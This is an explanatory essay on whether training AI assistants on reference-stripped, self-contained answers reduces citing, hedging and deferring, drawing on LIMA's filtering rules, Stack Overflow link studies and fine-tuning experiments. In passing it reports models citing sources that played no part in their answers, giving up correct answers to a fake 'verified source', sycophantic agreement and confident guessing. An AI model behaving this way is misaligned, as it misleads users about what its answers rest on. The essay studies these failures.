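# Does training on self-contained answers make AI assistants cite and defer less?

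## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn such a program into an assistant by training it further on example requests and answers. Some of those examples come from forum threads, articles and conversations, and the people who prepare them often remove links and mentions of other answers so that each answer can stand alone. One worry is that this teaches assistants to answer as if they were complete authorities, so that they seldom name a source, defer to text they have been given or send the reader elsewhere.

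An invented thread shows what goes missing. Someone on a forum for coffee equipment asks whether vinegar will do for descaling an espresso machine. A second member replies:

> As mentioned in the earlier reply, the deposit is limescale, so a mild acid will dissolve it. You can mix white vinegar with the same amount of water, run it through, and rinse twice. The rinsing steps are in the manual (link).

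Below this a third member comments that the manual in fact rules out vinegar, which attacks the machine's seals, and recommends citric acid. A training pair made from the thread keeps the question as the request and has this as the answer:

> The deposit is limescale, so a mild acid will dissolve it. You can mix white vinegar with the same amount of water, run it through, and rinse twice.

This is a self-contained answer, meaning one that can be read on its own, without the thread, document, links or other answers it came with. It is tidier than the original, but it is wrong for this machine and no longer contains anything that would help a reader discover the error.

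### From raw text to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large corpus, much of it web text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its output (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the Allen Institute for AI's whole recipe for one family of models and reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter phases took about 47 days, while everything afterwards took about nine.

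Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and stray web-page text. The web text used to train a base model also includes many examples of people citing, correcting and deferring to one another.

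Post-training covers every later step that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. SFT on requests paired with responses is usually called instruction tuning. For a request *i* and an answer made of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, training lowers the sum of −log P(*t*ₖ | *i*, *t*₁ … *t*ₖ₋₁) over the tokens of the answer. This raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the request and the answer so far. Developers commonly leave the request's tokens out of the sum, so the model is trained to predict answers but not users' requests. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, making "Mix white vinegar" more likely at a given point makes everything else less likely there, including "The manual says".

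The source of these examples has changed. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 examples, primarily written by humans. The 2024 Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, primarily synthetic, or written by other models. A synthetic answer was never part of a thread, so it has no references to lose, though it may reflect the manner of the model that wrote it.

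Next comes preference training, which rewards answers preferred by people or by a model of their judgments. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score new answers, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs less computation and trains the assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Lambert points out that SFT trains a model to reproduce a given text token by token, whereas preference training judges whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. Many developers then add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems.

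The stages overlap more than this order suggests. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into a late phase of base-model training, so comparing a base model with the assistant trained from it can understate the effect of that data.

All post-training text passes through a chat template, a set of markers that distinguish the user's text from the model's. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens. One marker opens the user's message, another opens the assistant's, and the model continues from there. Lambert lists three traditional roles: system (standing instructions, usually from the developer), user and assistant. The espresso thread had three people and a manual. A developer can paste the manual into the user's message, and many templates have extra markers for tools, but the basic format has one party asking and one answering,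 with no role for the bystander who says the answer is wrong.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. Context is the text it has when it answers, such as a document, search results or earlier messages. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) makes the same distinction between what a model learned in pretraining and what it sees when it answers. Türkoğlu recounts a small test of a system that retrieved passages from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia. It named world leaders with 70% accuracy for 2016 and 4% for 2018, and changing the copy changed the answers without any retraining of the part that wrote them. Context reliance is how often a model follows the context when it contradicts parametric knowledge, for example when the model would recommend vinegar from its weights but a pasted manual rules it out.

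### The claim as a chain

With these terms the worry becomes a causal claim with four links, all of which have to hold:

1. Developers remove references from training answers.
2. The model learns the manner of the answers that result, along with their content.
3. That manner spreads to questions unlike the ones in training.
4. Later training does not undo it.

Removal is the easiest step to check because some dataset builders publish their rules. *LIMA* (2023), for example, describes dropping Stack Exchange answers that refer to other answers and stripping links from the rest. Such a rule would discard the espresso answer, while another developer might keep it and cut the reference. Either way, the model isn't trained on an answer that refers to other answers.

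There is more agreement that a model picks up the manner of its training answers than the dispute around *LIMA* suggests. *LIMA* hypothesizes that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later tuning mostly selects a format for dealing with users. Lambert rejects this as an account of what post-training can achieve, citing the reasoning that reinforcement learning can bring out of a base model, but accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. The learning link requires only that tuning can teach a model a manner of answering.

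It is harder to be confident that the effect would spread beyond the kind of answers used in training. Narrow training can have wide effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a case in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it act more broadly as if it belonged to that century. But the absence of a link is less conspicuous than an archaic name, so it may not have such a wide effect.

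Lambert says that models "can recover from some noise" in their instruction data when further training stages follow. But according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt it never makes. A later reward could therefore bring back "check the manual" if SFT has only made it rarer, but if the phrase has almost vanished from the model's attempts, there is almost nothing to reward. The habit of omitting references may also persist simply because no later stage rewards them.

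Even if each link in this chain is plausible, the whole chain is less likely to be true than any single link. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

"Less" also needs a comparison, and the fair one is between two models with the same base, examples and later training, which differ only in whether the references stay in the answers. There appears to be no published experiment that trains such a pair and counts how often each model cites and defers. The nearest published claim is only about context. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) argues that standard instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer directly from a request, encourages it to rely on knowledge stored in its parameters. Its remedy places a relevant text before each training answer, so that the model learns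 to predict each token of the answer from the request, the text and the preceding tokens. This changes whether a document is present, so it doesn't test the effect of removing references from the answers.

### Five behaviours under one name

Deference here means giving weight to something outside the model's own memory by following it, naming it or pointing to it. The claim covers five behaviours, not all of which fit this definition.

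| Behaviour | What it would look like on the vinegar question |
|---|---|
| Following a supplied text | With the manual in the context, the answer rules out vinegar, whatever the weights favour |
| Naming a source (attribution) | "The manual rules out vinegar" |
| Hedging | "Vinegar is probably fine, though it may be hard on some seals" |
| Abstaining | "I don't know whether vinegar is safe in that machine" |
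| Referring, or asking first | "Check the manual", or "Which model do you have?" |

The member who recommended vinegar neither hedged nor admitted ignorance, so trimming that answer removed no example of either. To cover hedging and abstention, the claim must therefore also assume that a model trained on answers without references learns to sound authoritative in general. Hedges are also useful only if they track how often the model is right, a property called calibration, so adding "possibly" to every sentence would not help.

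A model can do one of these things and fail at another. Suppose the user pastes in the manual, which recommends citric acid. One reply recommends vinegar and cites the manual for it. Another follows the manual without mentioning it. A third recommends citric acid because the model's training already favoured that answer, then cites the manual because the wording matches. This citation is correct, since the manual supports the statement, but the manual played no part in the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls the missing property citation faithfulness, which requires the answer to depend causally on the document it cites.

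Real models also produce replies like the third one. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, took a model's correct sentence about Heath Ledger playing the Joker and copied four words of it onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article on Ledger was still in the context. Across three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, planted words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of the sentences tested. Three search agents built on that model stayed within five percentage points of its rate on each set, yet the four models abstained on anywhere from 15% to 52% of questions. Training evidently changed how often the models abstained far more than how often planted words moved their citations.

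Assistants sometimes defer too much. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a one-line note that credited a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been right without it. In three of the open model families, suppressing the internal signal most tied to that compliance affected it much more than it affected agreement with a user who made the same mistake. Models can also ask for help too often. You, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, gave seven open models a quiz with an expert on call, and raised the score penalty for consulting the expert until even a correct expert answer scored below the model's own wrong answer. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. An assistant that seldom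 sends anyone elsewhere in ordinary chat might do so constantly when the prompt offers it as an option, so "defers less" describes a model poorly unless the setting is specified.

### Other explanations for the same manner

If assistants do cite and defer little, training on self-contained answers is one of several possible causes, and we would expect different evidence if the cause were one of the others.

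Preference training is the obvious alternative explanation. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models inherit a bias from human raters, who often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. If so, the authoritative tone should grow during preference training, and the wording of the SFT answers should matter less. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found a similar pattern in a related habit. One Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training and remained elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed. The two causes can also work together, with SFT establishing the tone and raters rewarding it.

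Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to scoring that rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should always guess. If the test instead deducted a point for each error, the same guess would be worth −0.8 points on average. This incentive could explain why models seldom abstain or hedge, but it does little to explain why they omit links and citations, which such a test doesn't score.

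Product design could affect how much an assistant cites and defers even if the model's weights stay the same, because the developer decides whether the assistant can search, what its standing instructions say and how sources appear on the screen. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Epistemic Alignment* that users who want reputable sources, suitable uncertainty or several perspectives have no structured way to ask for them, so they share home-made prompts instead. If design is the cause, the same model should cite often in one product and rarely in another.

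The remaining possibility is that models lack the ability to cite and defer, rather than having learned not to. A model citing a document in its context has the source available, but it may have no record of where a fact in its weights came from. In a survey of 134 papers, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) counted 126 approaches that rely on external texts and 25 that rely on the model's own knowledge. They attributed this imbalance to technical difficulty and limited scalability. Lack of ability would explain missing citations in answers from memory, but not a failure to use or cite a manual in the context. It also fits poorly with the results of *The SMeL Test* (2025), in which models that could correctly identify the better sources still relied on the worst ones, even when told to ignore them.

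## What is cut when forum answers and documents become training examples?

The rules in *LIMA* for removing references from training answers are exact enough to apply to a forum thread by hand. In this 2023 experiment, researchers at Meta and three universities turned a base model into an assistant by training it on only 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums that includes the programming forum Stack Overflow. Another 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 were pieces of creative writing from Reddit. The team wrote 200 more and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks such as summarizing.

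### LIMA's rules

For the Stack Exchange examples, the team chose high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, then took the top answer to each if it had a score of at least 10. A program discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096. It also discarded answers written in the first person, identified by words such as "I" and "my", and answers that referred to other answers, identified by phrases such as "as mentioned". It then removed links, images and all formatting except code blocks and lists from the remaining answers. The team said the aim was to match the style of a helpful AI assistant.

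The wikiHow articles were not written as replies, so the team used each article's title as the request and its body as the answer. Where an article began with "This article", the team substituted "The following answer". It also removed links, images and certain sections of the text.

These two sources make up 60% of the examples but, going by the average lengths in the paper, about 84% of the tokens in the answers. Just over half of those tokens came from wikiHow alone. Most of the text that the model learned to reproduce had therefore passed through a step that deleted links.

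Taking one answer per question also left out all the comments and other answers. A correction like the one about the espresso machine's seals would have been lost at this stage, before any filter checked for references.

The rule against the first person may affect tone more than the rule against links. People on forums often hedge with "I think" or "in my experience", and both phrases contain a word the program searched for. Impersonal hedges could remain in the data. *LIMIT* (2023) reprints one training pair in which someone who can't afford to defend a patent asks whether to patent an algorithm. The answer opens by saying there is "no one right answer" and uses the word "may" five times, but it names no source and doesn't suggest talking to a lawyer. A model could learn from this example to hedge about an outcome without referring the reader to a source or an expert.

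In the published samples of its output, the trained model still sometimes referred users elsewhere. Asked to order a pizza, *LIMA* offered a link to the Domino's website but printed only the word "Link" in square brackets. It suggested that a user with a crush on a colleague consider talking to a friend or therapist. It told another user, who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, that they could speak to an animal control officer, and it claimed to have given dogs Benadryl itself. So the model still referred users to other people, and even wrote in the first person, despite the filters. A few samples can't establish how often it did so, but the filters had targeted links and references to other answers, so advice to consult a person could pass through them.

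### Other datasets, other cuts

A dataset builder can also get self-contained answers by choosing the right forum. For *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They chose it partly because answers there are supposed to be "entirely self contained". They used the highest-voted answer in each thread as the reference, although 63% of the threads had at least one other answer that met their vote threshold.

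The version of ELI5 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, preserves more information about links than LIMA did. In *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021) explain that it moves web addresses into a separate list and leaves numbered placeholders in the text. Developers can put the addresses back, but if they don't, the training text shows only that the writer linked to something, not what it was. The dataset also omits users' identifiers, and McMillan-Major and colleagues warn that people who use a model trained on it may never learn that Reddit users wrote the answers.

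ELI5 predates today's assistants, and its builders meant it for systems that write answers from web documents. But it has stayed in use, and *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) used 10,444 of its questions for training.

The documents in ELI5 are a weaker counter-example than they seem, because they aren't the sources the Reddit users relied on. Fan and colleagues gathered them afterwards by searching a web archive for pages that resembled each question. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) contrasts this with WebGPT, an OpenAI project whose annotators wrote their answers from documents that a search engine had returned. When Fan and colleagues checked 500 of their own pairs, the selected passages contained the complete answer in 65% of cases. In the remaining third or so, a model trained on the pair would learn to write things that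 the supplied text doesn't fully support. Adding the passages barely changed how much the output of one of their models overlapped with the human answers. The passages may have had little to do with the answers, or the 2019 model may have been too weak to use them.

The dataset databricks-dolly-15k is a better example of keeping the source. Databricks (2023), a data company, had its employees write this set of about 15,000 requests and answers. For some categories, they copied a reference text from Wikipedia into a separate field called "context". The copied text included Wikipedia's bracketed citation numbers, which the dataset's description, reposted on DagsHub, recommends that users remove. A proposed change in Databricks' repository removes them. Little is lost, because a citation number means nothing without its footnote. The passage remains beside the answer, so the model still gets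 practice in working from a text, but the training examples no longer show a writer marking where each statement came from.

Model-written datasets aren't cut from forum threads. An early one, Alpaca, consists of 52,000 pairs generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. According to *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, the cleaned version leaves out hallucinated answers, empty answers and requests for images. This cleaning doesn't target missing sources. If text-davinci-003 passed on a habit of omitting sources, that habit may have come from trimmed answers, but the model's full training data isn't public.

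Answers of this kind soon rivaled selected forum text as training data. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), models trained on 1,000 of Alpaca's longest answers, after some refinement, outperformed models trained on LIMA's 1,000. In a mostly synthetic recipe such as Tülu 3, a rule for cleaning forum answers can directly affect only a minority of the data. This weakens the claim if it means that developers remove references, but not if it means only that the training answers lack them, for whatever reason.

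The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data for Olmo 3, but leading laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish theirs. Outsiders therefore cannot count how many of their training answers began in a forum, or find out what the developers cut from those answers.

### How often do forum answers point elsewhere?

The size of the loss depends on how many references the original answers had. The best counts come from Stack Overflow. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Exploratory Study on the Repeatedly Shared External Links on Stack Overflow*, found 20.1 million posts and comments with links in data up to June 2019. Baltes, Treude and Robillard (2019), in *Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow*, reported 19 million questions, 28 million answers and 72 million comments on the site that December. These figures suggest that roughly one message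 in six contained a link. The share for answers alone could be quite different, since comments make up more than half of the total.

Many of those links were not useful references. Official documentation accounted for 18.2% of the external links that Liu and colleagues counted, and image hosting for another 11.7%. The documentation links number about 4.2 million, or one for every 28 messages on the site, so even a model that imitated Stack Overflow perfectly would link to documentation only occasionally. Removing the links could still matter if the model then almost never links at all.

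Baltes and colleagues also examined what links were for. They read 759 links to documentation (a category in which they included other Stack Overflow threads) and assigned each a purpose. The links came from discussions of two subjects, Android development and regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Grouping their categories by what the reader gets from the link gives these shares:

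| Purpose of the link | Regular expressions (279 links) | Android (480 links) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing the reader to a resource, background reading or a tool | 37% | 50% |
| Giving the source of a claim or of copied text | 14% | 12% |
| Explaining a concept or identifying a piece of software | 21% | 12% |
| Showing what the writer had already consulted | 10% | 13% |
| Other, unclear or unavailable | 18% | 14% |

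Links that referred readers elsewhere outnumbered links that cited a source by more than two to one for regular expressions and by four to one for Android. If that holds more widely, stripping links removes more examples of referral than of attribution. These ratios describe the sample, not the whole site, because the researchers drew up to 40 links for each kind of destination and took about half the links from questions and the comments beneath them.

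The writer neither quoted nor summarized the linked page for 73% of the regular-expression links and 83% of the Android links. When a developer deletes one of those links, none of the page's content remains in the answer.

Whether a cleaned answer keeps the name of a linked page depends on whether the program deletes the link's text or only its address. Baltes and colleagues quote a comment in which the writer recommends a section of the Java tutorial, using the section's name as the link text. Deleting only the address would leave a usable reference, but deleting the text too would remove the section's name. If the link text is just "here", the reference is lost either way. *LIMA* doesn't specify which method the team used, so its answers may have named more sources than the phrase "remove links" suggests.

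Readers notice the links. *Which is a better programming assistant?* (2023) compared people using ChatGPT with people using Stack Overflow. Seven participants named useful links as a strength of the forum, and links came up more often than its extra knowledge or its help with specific error messages.

### The case for removing references

Dataset builders have good reasons to cut text. The most obvious is that a model trained on phrases such as "see above" could learn to use them in a new chat that contains only one question, where they would refer to messages that don't exist. Deleting "As mentioned in the earlier reply" from the espresso answer was sensible for the same reason.

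Links also stop working over time. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Broken External Links on Stack Overflow*, tested the site's external links from a server in Virginia and retried the failures a month later from Singapore. They found that 14.2% of all the links were broken, as were 22.9% of those from August 2008, the site's first month. In the answers they sampled, 70% of the broken links had provided supporting information, such as an explanation of a concept or a step in a solution. Under one accepted answer, readers complained about a dead link on and off for six years, until the writer admitted losing the file. An address that a model has memorized stays as it was when training ended, even if a forum member later repairs the link.

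In the same thread, someone asks for the answer to "stand on its own". Stack Overflow's rules in *how to answer* also ask writers to quote the most relevant part of an important link and, as far as possible, make clicking it unnecessary. But they encourage links too. The ideal forum answer is therefore self-contained and still tells the reader where to check it, while LIMA's cleaning kept only the self-containment.

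Invented addresses are a more serious problem for a model without search. SFT rewards the model for predicting each token of an address, whether or not it could work out the address from the question or its weights. Some addresses are common enough to memorize. Liu and colleagues found that Stack Overflow users had shared one page of documentation for jQuery, a programming library, 8,269 times. But 83% of the distinct external links appeared only once on the site, and these accounted for 43% of all link shares. Training on such an address can teach the model what web addresses look like without teaching it that particular one. When it later answers a new question, it is likely to produce an address that looks right but leads nowhere. LIMA's bracketed "Link" is less useful than a working address but less harmful than a false one.

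Some evidence also suggests that cleaning improves answers, though it doesn't isolate the effect of removing references. *LIMA* compared two smaller models, one trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and the other on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of their answers from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data scored about half a point higher. However, the filters selected for votes and length as well as style, so the gain could have come entirely from training on better answers. The grades also didn't measure whether a reader could check the answers.

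These arguments count against dead links and dangling cross-references much more than against naming sources. An editor could change "The rinsing steps are in the manual (link)" to "The machine's manual gives the rinsing steps". The new sentence makes sense in a new chat, has no link that could break and still tells the reader where to look. A model might still learn to invent manuals instead of links, but it wouldn't be trained on links that it has little chance of knowing. Rewriting takes more work than running a filter, which may be why a team with many thousands of threads would prefer to delete.

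Another option is to keep what the answer refers to. *LIMA* does this on a small scale, although the team's aim was to improve conversation. They added 30 dialogues, 20 of them adapted from Stack Exchange comment chains, to the original 1,000 examples and trained a new version of the model. In test conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In such a dialogue, a phrase like "as I mentioned" can refer to an earlier message in the context. The team still edited the comments to fit the assistant's style.

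## How could a manner of answering spread from training examples to everything a model says?

SFT trains a model to match how often writers send readers elsewhere, as well as what they say. Suppose a share *p* of the training answers to some kind of question send the reader elsewhere, and the model does so with probability *q*. Its average loss on that choice is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A model that fits its examples well will therefore send people elsewhere about as often as the writers did.

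Dropping answers changes *p*. In an invented set of 100 forum answers, 30 refer the reader to a manual, a link or another person. A filter drops 27 of those 30. Of the 73 answers that remain, 3 still refer elsewhere, so the rate falls from 30% to 4.1%.

The 27 dropped answers aren't a random sample, because people tend to refer elsewhere when a question needs it. Suppose 40 of the 100 questions depend on an outside source, such as the manual for a particular machine, and that their answers contain 28 of the 30 referrals. The filter drops 25 of those 28 and both of the others:

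| | Answers before | Referring elsewhere | Answers after | Referring elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need an outside source | 40 | 28 (70%) | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Other questions | 60 | 2 (3%) | 58 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 30 (30%) | 73 | 3 (4.1%) |

Most of the questions that needed outside help are now gone, and most of those left have answers from people who managed without it. If the developer had instead edited out the same 27 references and kept all 100 answers, only 3 of the 40 harder questions (7.5%) would still have had a referral. Editing keeps more questions, but it turns 25 answers that relied on a source into examples of answering without one. LIMA's rules removed some answers and edited others.

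Real training only approximates this arithmetic. A base model starts with its own rate of referral, and a short run of SFT may not move it all the way. If a product always picks the most likely option when choosing words, a 70% chance of a referral becomes a certainty and a 20% chance becomes zero, so users could see a much larger change than the one in the model's probabilities.

### Imitating someone who knows more

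Copying how often a writer refers to other sources causes problems when the writer and the model know different things. Gao (2021) made this argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* about behaviour cloning, which trains a system to reproduce what an expert did, as SFT does. A person who knows more than the model has less need to ask questions or look things up. The model learns to do so just as rarely but lacks the person's knowledge, so to imitate the person it has to guess the missing fact and state it as confidently as someone who had seen it.

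The probability of an answer *x* is P(*x*) = Σ P(*x* | *h*) P(*h*), where *h* is what only the writer knew and the sum is over every possible *h*. Sampling from P(*x*) is equivalent to drawing *h* at random from P(*h*) and then answering as if it were known to be true.

Suppose 70% of espresso machines tolerate vinegar, and every forum member looks up the user's machine before replying. They answer, without hedging, either that vinegar is fine or that it will ruin the seals. A perfect imitator with no way to identify the user's machine will give the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time. It will be wrong in 42% of cases and will never ask about the machine. Gao adds that nothing in the answer shows that the model guessed. Conversely, a model that has more information than the writer had will collect information it doesn't need.

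Removing references makes this problem worse. "The manual rules out vinegar" shows how the writer found out. If the manual isn't mentioned, the same advice reads like something an expert already knows, and the model has one fewer example of looking something up.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about facts in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared two questions that might appear in training data, one about the genre of *Star Wars* and one about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The base model already knows the genre, so that example teaches it to give correct answers. But if it has never encountered the film, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. The people writing the examples usually can't tell which answers the base model already knows. Schulman thought that examples could teach a model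 to express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, but not when to do so, and he proposed reinforcement learning for that.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limited the argument to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, which excludes creative writing and tasks that come with a text. If the model doesn't know a training answer, it may memorize only that question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful. If it generalizes instead, it learns to make things up. Goldberg also applied the argument to models trained on another model's answers. Such a model learns to make up answers when only the other model knew the facts, and perhaps to decline questions that it could have answered.

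Readers raised two objections under Goldberg's post. The first reader pointed out that, in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models trained with SFT hallucinated less than both base models and models trained with RLHF. Another reader replied that SFT did better than RLHF only for the largest model. The second objection was that training which updates all the weights should simply teach the model that the film is called *Solo*.

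### What models do with unfamiliar questions

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns facts like the title of that film. They first collected 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S base model, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then trained the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

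The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the team stopped training after five to ten passes through the data, when the model did best on a separate set of questions, the unknown facts had done almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and the harm was considerable. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on new questions fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8%. On questions that the base model had answered correctly with all ten sets of examples, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The second objection was therefore half right, since the model eventually learned the new facts but became worse at giving answers it had known before training.

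This harm also spread to other kinds of question. Gekhman and colleagues summarized their results in an equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Here accuracy is in percent, *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *u* is the same share for unknown facts. For seven kinds of question absent from training, the equation became 36.2 + 3.2*k* − 3.0*u*. Learning unknown facts about where places are, for example, made the model worse at saying who founded organizations. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy on these new kinds of question by a little over a third as much as on the kinds used in training.

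Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to give answers with no basis in what it knew. But the new facts could also have interfered with old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes evidence for interference from Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that after a model learned a new fact, the words of the answer became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

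Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". With early stopping, the new model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained on the original answers had answered every question with 43.0% accuracy. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong ones from 57% to 22%. More training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. This doesn't show whether the new facts or the practice in guessing had reduced accuracy, since the change removed both.

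The experiment used only one model and very short answers, but others have found similar effects. Gekhman and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who got consistent results with multiple-choice questions, and Ghosal and colleagues (2024), who found that training on well-known facts produced more accurate models than training on obscure ones. They also describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to testing what happens when a source is removed. One training set contained answers from a pretrained model, and the other contained answers from a version that could retrieve texts. Training on the second set made the model less factual, as Gao's argument predicts, but the experiment measured accuracy, not how often the model cited sources.

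Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to isolating the habit. They kept the questions the same and changed the answers the model was trained to give to unfamiliar ones. A model with no useful knowledge about a question can still lower its loss by matching the overall mix of training answers to unfamiliar questions, so they expected it to fall back on that mix when given a new unfamiliar question.

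The team tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one multiple-choice training set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the correct option for unfamiliar questions was always B or C. As the test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on the second set moved towards half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

They also trained three models on trivia questions:

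- The first learned the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- The second learned to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. It said so more often as the test questions became less familiar.
- The third learned from just as many "I don't know" answers, but the team had assigned them at random. How often it said "I don't know" did not depend on how familiar the question was.

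The third model matters most for references because it suggests that a filter's effect depends on which answers lose their references as well as how many do. In the invented forum set, the filter removes references mainly from answers to the questions that needed them, and those answers may set the model's default for questions it can't answer. If manner works like content here, the model will sound most self-sufficient on the questions it is least able to answer, and putting references back at random won't fix that. But Kang and colleagues drew their test questions from the same source as their training questions, so they showed a default spreading between trivia questions, not from trivia to a different subject such as legal advice.

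They also found that reinforcement learning could change the default. The model received a reward of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, it guessed if the reward for abstaining was also −3, and abstained if that reward was 0. In longer pieces, reinforcement learning with a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar claims raised the share of true statements from 47% to 64% in biographies and from 45% to 80% in plot summaries. On obscure subjects, the model did this by giving less information. Asked about *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a town, the two sisters and the actresses. The new model's answer was only that two elderly sisters live together in Maine, and neither model referred the reader to another source.

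### How much the answers teach by themselves

A model can learn a manner of answering from answers alone. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the answers in the LIMA dataset and left the requests blank. An automated judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a normally tuned model 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time in the same comparison. Results were similar for a second base model, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining.

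A manner of answering probably spreads because base models can already match answers to requests. Given a request, the base Llama model assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer to a different request in 80.4% of cases, and instruction tuning didn't improve on that. The model still had to learn what kind of text to write, and in this experiment it learned that from LIMA's trimmed answers.

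An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found that a model can even learn when to give a certain type of answer from the answers alone. They trained models on 1,000 ordinary answers mixed with 100, 200 or 500 refusals that explained which safety rule applied, again leaving out the requests. These models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests and refusals together, and both groups refused harmless requests about equally often.

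The wording of "Check the machine's manual" also gives a clue about where it belongs, so a model might learn to use it in the right places from fairly few examples. The smallest share of refusals that An and colleagues tried was about 9% of the training answers, roughly twice the 4.1% of referrals left after filtering in the invented set. Including requests in the training data still helps, though. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the detailed requirements in a set of test prompts when trained on pairs, compared with 69% when trained without the requests.

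Other results from Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a manner of answering may not spread far. They trained models on a single kind of task, such as writing poems, recipes or Python code, and found that most of them still answered other requests in an ordinary way. A Llama model trained only on poems wrote ordinary prose when asked about the names of US states, and it beat the normally tuned model in 22.9% of comparisons. A model trained on mathematics problems used their style for similar questions, but on most others the only trace of its training was that it ended with four hash marks and a number. However, a model trained on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game.

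Like the hash marks, a lack of references can run through every training answer regardless of subject. It may also have less far to spread than the style of a poem, because a typical instruction dataset covers so many subjects that most ordinary questions resemble something in it. It has further to spread when a user pastes in a manual or a product supplies search results, since forum answers give a model little practice with either. The claim is therefore more plausible for answers from memory than for answers based on a supplied text.

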